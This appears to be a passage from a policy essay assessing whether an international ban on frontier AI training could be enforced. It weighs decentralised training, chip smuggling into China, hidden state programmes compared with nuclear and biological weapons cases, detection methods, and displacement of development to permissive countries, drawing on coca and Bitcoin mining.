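A more recent experiment offers a rough check on this estimate. In *Agora*, published in July 2026, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe how their company, Pluralis Research, trained a model over the internet with 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards at home. Contributors joined and left throughout the 40 days of training. The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. It was only slightly worse than a version trained in a single data centre, and the network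 was 63 per cent as efficient as a cluster of H100s.

The published speeds imply that all 330 contributors together had about as much rated computing power as 40 H100s. After the loss of efficiency, they did the work of roughly 25, which would cost a million dollars. Performing the 6 × 10^26 operations of a frontier run in the same 40 days would have taken 23,000 times as many contributors:

$$330 \times \frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{2.6 \times 10^{22}} \approx 7.6 \text{ million}$$

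This assumes that efficiency would not fall as the network grew, which is very optimistic. The number is far smaller than Plan A's because a gaming computer is much faster than a typical phone or laptop. But 7.6 million people would not keep the secret for long, and the organisers would probably have to pay them for the electricity.

Consumer hardware could be much more useful for exceeding a low limit. On the same arithmetic, about 13,000 such contributors could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 40 days, and about 1,400 could do so in a year. Enforcement would then depend on finding the organisers, since inspectors could not realistically visit every home with a good graphics card.

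### The market in smuggled chips

The closest thing to a black market in AI is the trade in Nvidia chips that American law forbids exporting to China without a licence. The United States had already tightened these controls once before April 2025, when it extended them to the H20, one of the slower chips Nvidia had designed to comply with them. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China over about the next three months.

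Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, usually lawfully.

Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. To get from there to the total, Epoch AI had to guess how many cases go undetected. The reasoning behind one half of its model is roughly

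$$\text{smuggled} \approx \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{share that really reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

If half of the alleged chips arrived and the authorities detected a quarter of the trade, the total would be about 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they detected 10 per cent, and fewer than 200,000 if they detected 80 per cent. Epoch AI took its central guess of 25 per cent from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble smuggling closely.

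As a check, it also estimated the trade from dealers' sales. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 dealers in China, with typical orders ranging from dozens of chips to a couple of thousand. Multiplying the number of dealers by their likely sales gave a middle figure of 700,000, against 530,000 from the cases. The two figures roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both rely on a lot of guesswork and some of the same evidence.

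Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips in 2024, or perhaps 10 per cent of China's training compute, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that estimate into 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Official import and export figures are also evidence of a large trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found further signs of diversion in six months of government records and said its findings almost certainly understated the problem.

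A few large operations account for most of the known trade. American prosecutors allege that employees of Super Micro, a server manufacturer, sold $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they specify that $510 million worth arrived. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia later found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The American government is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has charged nobody there, and the company denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 chips among the allegations but says it is possible that none went to China.

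Enforcement increased in 2026. By November, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reported. An October indictment alleged that servers worth more than $300 million had been diverted, and Hart noted that such offences can carry sentences of up to 20 years. Taiwan is prosecuting nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 74 servers that allegedly reached China and 56 more that the coast guard seized. Nvidia said it had found no indication that its employee knew of the scheme, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. American investigators have also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*, and officials have reportedly hidden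 location trackers in some shipments they expected smugglers to divert. By December the Commerce Department had said it would require licences to ship advanced chips to five more countries, with exceptions for some American firms, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported.

None of this has made smuggled chips very expensive. Epoch AI suggests they may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. By comparison, bootleg beer cost eight times as much as legal beer had, and methamphetamine tripled in price when agents shut down its suppliers. The modest mark-up implies that chip smugglers have seen little risk of losing their goods or going to prison, at least until the recent cases.

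Smugglers also moved to more powerful chips, as the iron law of prohibition would predict. In 2024 most smuggled chips were H100s and similar models. By 2025 about half were the newer and faster B200s and B300s, which the Financial Times called the most sought after. But lawful buyers were moving to the same chips, so smuggling probably explains little of the change.

A few dozen dealers got hundreds of thousands of tightly controlled chips across a border, which gives the comparison with Prohibition some support. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, the smuggled chips would be enough for almost three frontier training runs. The Super Micro scheme alone allegedly handled about 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what one run needs. By contrast, nobody has smuggled enriched uranium on anything like an industrial scale.

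But this market depends on China being a safe place to sell. Selling the chips is legal there, so dealers can advertise online and buyers can install them in ordinary data centres. Under a worldwide ban, by contrast, an illegal developer would have to hide the chips for months or years after getting them. The export controls also let companies elsewhere buy as many chips as they like, so smugglers can start with a lawful purchase. If every large sale needed approval and inspectors checked where the chips went, as the MIRI treaty proposes, far fewer would be available to divert. These differences would not apply in countries outside a national ban.

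### What a private group could build

A private group could not train a frontier model in secret today. It would need about 230,000 H100s, billions of dollars and as much electricity as a city of several hundred thousand people. No criminal organisation is known to have run anything comparable, and a company of that size could not hide from the government of the country where it worked. Spreading the machines across many sites would reduce the electricity needed at each one, but it would involve thousands or millions of people, any of whom could reveal the project.

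The group could probably train a model somewhat above the treaty's limit, though. A thousand H100s are only 0.15 per cent of the chips that smugglers may already have moved into China. With a thousand, the group could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in five months, or pass the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in just over a year. It would still need expert staff and money for failed experiments. The model would be at least a few years behind the leading ones, and anyone who only wanted a model that good could download one and adapt it instead.

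This limit on private groups will weaken as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as the drug-war commenter estimated, the compute needed to match a frontier model of 2025 will fall from 6 × 10^26 operations to DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24 in

$$8 \times \log_2 \frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{24}} \approx 58 \text{ months}$$

or about five years. A group with a thousand hidden chips could then build something as good as Grok 4. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how far such a model is from superintelligence. Alexander expects that a deal between governments who distrust each other will become impossible once anyone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of computers a university might own. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. A permanent ban has no such end date, so it would have to slow the research itself or accept that small groups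 will eventually be able to break it.

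## Whether a state could run a secret programme

A government could pay for the 230,000 chips that no private group could buy, and its own police would guard the site, so it would only have to deceive other governments. Advocates of a ban expect that to be hard because, they argue, uranium enrichment needs large facilities that inspectors can find and frontier AI needs even larger ones. They are right about AI in 2026, but enrichment has not needed large, easily found facilities since the 1960s.

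### How large an enrichment plant has to be

Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the United States built a gaseous diffusion plant during the Second World War, fits the advocates' description well. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who compares Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and, in 2014, might have cost as little as $20 million.

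A rough calculation supports him. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. If the waste is 0.3 per cent uranium-235, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 190 units. The IAEA assumes that a country's first bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which means about 28 kilograms of this material and a little over 5,000 units. Modern commercial centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, and diffusion plants used about 2,400. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that gives

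$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 50}{8{,}760} \approx 29 \text{ kW} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{5{,}000 \times 2{,}400}{8{,}760} \approx 1{,}370 \text{ kW}$$

A country's first centrifuges would probably be much less efficient than commercial ones. But even if they used five times as much electricity, the plant would draw about 140 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets.

The 1.4 megawatts for diffusion is less than Oak Ridge's reputation suggests, and many ordinary factories use that much. Oak Ridge was so conspicuous partly because small diffusion plants were impractical. Each barrier separates the two kinds of uranium so slightly that the gas has to pass through thousands of them, and only a large output justifies building so many.

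| Activity | Electricity use |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | about 0.03 MW |
| Diffusion, for the same output | about 1.4 MW |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1.2 MW |
| 230,000 H100s, enough for a frontier run of 2025 | about 280 MW |
| Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle | up to about 1,037 MW |

A frontier training run uses about ten thousand times as much electricity as the centrifuge plant, so it would be much harder to overlook. But a thousand H100s, enough to exceed the MIRI treaty's limit, use only about as much as a gaseous diffusion plant sized to make one bomb.

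The gap may not last. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for a bomb by a factor of 48, about two decades after Oak Ridge opened. If AI algorithms doubled in efficiency every eight months, as the drug-war commenter estimated, they would make the same saving in

$$8 \times \log_2 48 \approx 45 \text{ months}$$

The centrifuge also spread through people who knew how to build it. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, by Wood, Glaser and Kemp, describes how American intelligence agents intercepted Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, after his release in 1956. They persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. That work led to a new generation of machines in the United States and in the countries of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After Khan took Dutch designs to Pakistan, the technology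 spread to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### Hidden programmes and how others found them

Iraq hid a large programme that used a lot of electricity. In the 1980s it relied mainly on an electromagnetic enrichment method that the Americans had used during the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly, but they checked only the material and sites it had declared, and they reported nothing wrong. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. American analysts had pictures of the main enrichment site but had not worked out what it was for. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. By then Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium, far less than it needed for a bomb.

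Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a stronger but voluntary agreement under which inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places and test them for traces of uranium. Inspectors of an AI treaty would have no equivalent test, because a training run leaves no physical residue once the chips are gone. They would also struggle to recognise a suspicious building, since it would look much the same from above as thousands of lawful data centres.

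An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, in August 2002. Inspectors who visited the following February found underground halls with room for about 50,000 centrifuges, but Iran had not yet begun enriching uranium in them. Iran then began building a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western intelligence agencies watched the work for some years. The plant was not yet running when the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it.

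North Korea hid its enrichment work more successfully. American officials had accused it of seeking enrichment equipment as early as 2002, yet in November 2010 it surprised Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with a tour of a finished centrifuge hall. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall stood in the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which satellites had photographed for years. In 2018 outside researchers identified a suspected second plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, that may have been running for more than a decade.

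Exiles, spies and the North Koreans themselves revealed these plants; nobody found them from their electricity use. Western agencies caught Libya through its purchases. In October 2003 they diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts there, and in December Libya gave up its programme, which had not produced any enriched uranium. Libya is the most encouraging case for people who want to track AI chips. However, all these programmes were eventually discovered, so they may make discovery look easier than it is.

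Discovering one secret plant does not reveal what else a state may have hidden. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear material, activities and sites in Iran for more than two decades. The agency pursued one inquiry from 2002 to 2015, paused while a deal limiting Iran's programme was in force, and opened another major inquiry in 2019.

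### Kemp's argument against relying on supply controls

Most efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons restrict the sale of sensitive equipment. Kemp (2014), who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this approach no longer works for centrifuges.

According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that lack of access to technology held countries back until the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, which he thinks many or most developing countries could now match. MIT News reports that he also found that the policies in force in 2014 would not have prevented the earlier programmes. He thinks this is because the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stood still while countries' industrial abilities have grown.

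Kemp adds that centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect. If a country can make the machines itself and hide them, restricting exports and searching for plants will not stop a determined government. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why countries seek nuclear weapons. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium with centrifuges but have no nuclear weapons, which suggests that motives matter.

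Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agreed in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the conclusion deserved serious debate, but he doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

Controls can also delay a country without stopping it permanently. Iran began working on centrifuges in the mid-1980s but did not enrich uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Export controls were not the only cause of that delay, but two decades would be a very good result for an AI treaty. Kemp's evidence is much stronger against the idea that controls can keep a technology scarce forever than against the idea that they can delay its spread.

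His argument does not currently apply to AI chips. A country can build its own centrifuges with ordinary industrial skills, but Huawei still struggles to make enough good AI chips, even with a great power's backing. Chips also keep improving, so a country trying to catch up must meet a rising standard, which centrifuge builders did not have to do.

But Kemp's reasoning about time does apply. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of AI takes fewer chips, while more countries learn to make them. If that level turns out to be dangerous, a supply control that works in 2026 could fail in the 2030s. Governments would then have to rely on each other not wanting to build such AI. Ban advocates already hope that fear of superintelligence will have this effect, and a few more years of scarce chips would give advocates time to persuade people.

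### What inspectors know about Iran's uranium

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily and recorded the uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Their last accounts list 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its heaviest fighting wound down in April.

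*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 which says inspectors can no longer verify where either stock is or what state it is in. They therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the uranium, though this does not mean they have found a secret bomb programme. Iran had already enriched the 440.9 kilograms to 60 per cent, which takes most of the effort needed to reach 90. Shafaq News reported in June that the unverified uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

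Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the bombing targeted.

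Iran let inspectors into its Bushehr power station twice in the autumn of 2026, but nowhere else. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

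Bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections from which the rest of the world knew how much uranium Iran had. This is a problem for proposals, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, that would use force as a last resort to enforce an AI ban, because a government that expects its declared data centres to become targets has a reason not to declare them.

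Large numbers of chips would be harder to lose track of than uranium. Iran's highly enriched uranium weighs less than half a tonne. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the servers for 230,000 of these chips weigh about 3,700 tonnes, and they need hundreds of megawatts of power. A trained model would be easier to lose track of, because bombing a data centre after training would destroy the chips but might leave a copy of the weights somewhere else.

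### A banned programme with tens of thousands of staff

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Western governments had a strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

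The Soviet case shows that a government with a strong secret police can keep a large workforce quiet for well over a decade, which no private group could do. A large workforce alone therefore does not make a state programme likely to leak. The case is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, because the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union broke, did not provide for inspections.

Suspicion may also have helped to sustain the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, though the United States had ended its offensive programme by presidential order in 1969. A government that wrongly suspects its rival may start a programme as a precaution, which is why Scher and colleagues put so much emphasis on assuring each party that the others have no secret AI projects.

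### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed estimate for AI comes from Plan A, a managed slowdown scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to act shortly before superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and they delay it until 2040. Because neither government trusts the other, the plan has a supplement on covert projects that estimates how much China could get away with.

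The designers assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and American enforcement are competent. They estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could obtain chips amounting to 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's summary uses a figure of 98.5 per cent traceable, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

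A commenter on the plan gave the middle estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 0.75 per cent of the 200 million or so that the scenario assumes the world will have by the start of 2029. However, the secret Chinese project in the scenario's story has only about 500,000. The designers say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The threefold difference between two of their own figures is consistent with that uncertainty.

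The number also depends heavily on when an agreement begins, because an early one would leave less to hide even if inspectors were no better at their job. Three quarters of 1 per cent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be about 118,000, half of what a frontier run of that year needed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on a count of chips, or 2.8 million, based on an estimate of how much computing its AI companies need. If that is right, China would have to conceal more than half of its AI chips to hide 1.5 million now.

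The plan's method is weakest where it relies on sales records, because the paperwork for the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China presumably lists the wrong owners. Some of those chips are in ordinary commercial data centres. Inspectors with access could count them, but would have to find the buildings without much help from Nvidia's records. The plan's estimate also assumes a competent American government. It is mainly about Chinese cheating, although the United States has many more chips and China would have just as much reason to worry about a secret American project.

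### What a hidden stock could train

Suppose that a government did hide 1.5 million H100-equivalents, achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed and ran them for 100 days. The training run would then perform

$$1.5 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{27}$$

operations. That is about nine times the size of the largest runs of 2025, such as the one for Grok 4, and about 5,000 times the MIRI treaty's limit. At the 30 per cent of rated speed assumed for the private groups, it would still be more than six times as large as Grok 4's.

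Even the low end of the estimate would give a government enough chips to break the treaty. One thousandth of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 is about 16,000. Running at 30 per cent of their rated speed, they would reach 10^24 operations in two and a half days. In a year they could perform about 1.5 × 10^26, a quarter of the computation of a 2025 frontier run. A government that cheated on this scale could train a model far beyond the legal limit but probably could not match the leading companies of the day.

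If no agreement stopped those companies and their largest runs grew only threefold a year after 2025, slower than the recent trend, those runs would reach about 5 × 10^28 operations in 2029, ten times as many as the secret run. Under a ban, though, the secret run would have no lawful competitors and would be the largest training run anywhere. People who think that one hidden project defeats a ban would not be reassured that the companies might have built something larger.

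The electricity use would be hard to hide. 1.5 million H100 chips and their cooling would use about 1,800 megawatts, more than twice San Diego's average demand. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the same computing capacity in 2029 might need a quarter as much, or 450 megawatts. That is still about 15,000 times as much as the centrifuge plant uses.

Describing the plan's answer to how soon such a project could become decisive, Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that an AI trained on 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvements in which AI systems build better ones. This is because research progress depends heavily on computing power. In the scenario, the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about half of the world's 200 million do AI research, so the project has a two-hundredth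 of the computing power that everyone else uses for that research.

Whether a gap of that size lasts ten years depends on algorithms. If their efficiency doubled every eight months and the secret project had access to the improvements, its chips could do what all the world's research chips had done at the start in

$$8 \times \log_2 200 \approx 61 \text{ months}$$

The gap would last ten years only if algorithmic efficiency doubled no more often than about every 16 months. This test is crude, because an intelligence explosion might need more computing than the whole research effort of 2029, or much less. But it explains why Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress as well as count chips.

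### Objections to the estimate

The commenter who cited the 1.5 million chips suspected that they could be enough to matter. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The hidden chips would then have the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains, and a state with efficient enough algorithms could use them to run human-level researchers at many times human speed. This is more a possibility to guard against than a forecast, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude and nobody knows how to write such algorithms. One reply pointed out that the 1.5 million figure ignores the chance that inspectors later detect the project. Another argued that secret projects can obtain new algorithms much more easily than new chips, which is why the plan lets lawful computing power grow while limiting research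 on algorithms.

Other readers disagreed about what to do with the algorithms. Plan A would require companies to publish their research ideas, which would make cheating in the laboratories easier to notice but also give every secret project the same ideas. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted governments to restrict publication, as Washington has long restricted research on radar and nuclear weapons, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret, so the agreement would hold only if each feared superintelligence enough not to build it even when sure of not getting caught. One of the scenario's authors replied that limiting researchers' speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks,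 though he was open to stricter measures if there were the political will for them.

One alternative raised in the discussion relies less on restraining ideas. Governments would restrict the supply of chips, instead of building many more data centres, and let algorithms improve slowly. One participant guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. A smaller world stock of chips would also leave fewer for a cheat to divert. It would also reduce a danger that Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, sees in Plan A. He warns that the plan would build up large amounts of computing power barred from AI research, which governments could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed.

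A secret superintelligence might also need to build robots, factories and more chips before it could threaten other countries. One commenter argued that it would, unless it could make advanced weapons in a basement, and that construction on that scale would be visible and invite bombing. This argument would apply best in a world with little advanced computing and few robots. Plan A's world would have plenty of both, so rivals might take longer to notice anything unusual.

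### How others might detect a secret AI project

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that satellites can detect a large data centre's heat, but their colleagues at MIRI do not want a treaty to depend on that. They prefer to track chips from the factory because secret data centres may be hard to find and because distributed training allows several sites to train one model together. Building permits, which help Epoch AI's public search, would be of little use in a country that does not publish them.

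A government could also try to cheat at declared sites by running forbidden training on chips that inspectors had already counted. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring what those chips are doing would take one or two years to get ready. Until then, inspectors could be confident about where most chips were without knowing what all of them were computing.

People may reveal a secret project even when its hardware goes undetected. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers say about AI development. Whistleblower protection is a weaker safeguard against governments, as the Soviet case suggests, though Pasechnik did eventually talk. American officials evidently still value informants, since in 2026 the State Department offered $20 million for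 information about Iran's nuclear work. Outsiders can also notice when well-known researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Time favours the searchers if a secret project needs many years. If the chance of detection is $q$ in each year and does not change, the project stays hidden for $n$ years with probability

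$$(1-q)^n$$

If a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of being detected each year, it has about a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. At 20 per cent a year, that falls to about 11 per cent, though a two-year project would still have a 64 per cent chance. The yearly chance would not really stay constant, since diverting chips is probably the riskiest stage and intelligence agencies improve with experience. One of the plan's designers thought inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was more confident about 2040, when the scenario assumes reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify what chips are doing.

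Alexander considers the collapse of an agreement a bigger danger than secret cheating. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two and a half years before the United States withdrew. A government that leaves openly can use all its chips at once without having to hide anything.

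## Whether development would move to permissive jurisdictions

A company that wanted to keep working towards superintelligence after its own country banned it might not need to hide, because it could move to a permissive jurisdiction and continue openly. Satellite pictures and informants are little use against a laboratory that isn't hidden. Governments that objected would have to put pressure on the host country or on the laboratory's suppliers.

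ControlAI cites a report in The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, suggested in OpenAI's early days that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. OpenAI did not do this, and it faced no ban at the time. Researchers already cross borders for ordinary business reasons. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened his next company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and Yann LeCun left Meta to start one in France.

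### Coca and the balloon effect

Drug researchers call this kind of displacement the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon at one end pushes the air to the other. The standard example is coca, the bush whose leaves contain cocaine. Nearly all coca grows in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia. In the early 1990s Peru grew the most, and traffickers flew the half-processed drug to Colombia for finishing. Peru's air force, with American help, began shooting down suspected smuggling planes. Buyers stopped coming, the price of Peruvian leaf collapsed, and many farmers abandoned their fields.

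By the United Nations' estimates, the area under coca in Peru and Bolivia fell from 164,000 hectares in 1995 to 58,000 in 2000, while Colombia's rose from 51,000 to 163,000. In thousands of hectares, the share of the loss that reappeared in Colombia was

$$\frac{163 - 51}{164 - 58} \approx 1.06$$

so the region ended up with slightly more coca than before. COHA, the Council on Hemispheric Affairs, a Washington research group, describes production as pushed around the three countries for at least forty years. It considers displacement the crucial reason why enforcement has failed.

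The next decade fits the metaphor less well. Colombia sprayed its coca from the air and pulled it up by hand, and by 2012 its area had fallen to 48,000 hectares. Peru and Bolivia together grew back only to 86,000:

$$\frac{86 - 58}{163 - 48} \approx 0.24$$

About a quarter of the lost area reappeared across the border. Some of the rest moved within Colombia. A study of 2001 to 2005 that Russler co-wrote found that spraying reduced coca mainly by displacing it to other parts of the country. Growers also got more cocaine from each hectare, so output fell less than area did. The decline in area did not last. Colombia had about 253,000 hectares of coca in 2023, far more than in 2000.

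Researchers disagree about how general the balloon effect is. Castro and Díaz España found evidence of it when they modelled the area under coca in all three countries together from 1990 to 2009. Critics reply that the metaphor implies a fixed amount of production that must always go somewhere. In their account of the Peruvian air campaign, coca moved to Colombia partly because Colombian traffickers were already reorganising their business, and partly because governments applied pressure selectively and had weak security forces. Russler likewise found less coca where the Colombian state had a strong presence. On these accounts, production moved when another place had suitable land, a weak government and buyers.

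### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to AI because it needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Miners earn new coins by running machines that race to guess a number. The hashrate is the total number of guesses these machines make each second, usually given in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses).

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the locations reported by several mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their work and split the coins. Its *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share was falling well before the country banned mining in June 2021, and that the shares of the United States and Kazakhstan were already rising.

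| Share of the world's Bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (declared) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |

The figures for 2026 come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, so they may not match the Cambridge series exactly.

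The ban took effect quickly. The world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, according to Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off at about the same time. But Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that the network as a whole earns coins at a steady rate. Once it had adjusted, each machine still running earned more:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.38} \approx 1.6 \text{ times as many coins}$$

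Anyone who could find cheap power abroad had a strong incentive to restart the idle machines there. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the hashrate had almost fully recovered by late December and reached a record 248 exahashes a second in February 2022. The American share of the hashrate doubled between April and August partly because the total had shrunk, but American miners also expanded, from 26 exahashes a second in June to 71 the following January.

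A government that welcomes an industry can change its mind when the industry strains the electricity grid, as Kazakhstan's soon did with Bitcoin mining. Mining there peaked in October 2021, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown disrupted it. The government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries by mid-2026.

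Some Bitcoin miners stayed in China after the ban. Declared mining there was zero in July and August 2021, then 30 exahashes per second in September, more than a fifth of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much capacity in a month. They think many miners had kept working in secret, using foreign internet connections to hide their locations, and stopped hiding them once the ban seemed less threatening. Covert miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites.

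Bitcoin mining in China has continued despite the 2021 ban. In late 2025, the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that miners were exploiting cheap power and a boom in data-centre construction. Miners can falsify their location data, but sales of mining machines support it. Canaan, a large manufacturer of the machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

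If China would otherwise have kept its 46 per cent share of world Bitcoin mining, its present 12.2 per cent share means that about 27 per cent of its mining continued despite the ban. The true share is probably higher, because China was already losing ground to other countries. The ban therefore probably stopped well over half of the mining that would have happened in China, but it reduced mining worldwide for only about six months.

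### Why AI training is harder to move

Bitcoin machines work independently, so a miner can split 1,000 of them between Texas and Kazakhstan, join a pool from both places, and earn as much as if they were all in one warehouse. A frontier training run needs its chips together, or at a few enormous sites. A company that moved abroad would need a country with hundreds of spare megawatts in one place, which rules out most of the places where miners went.

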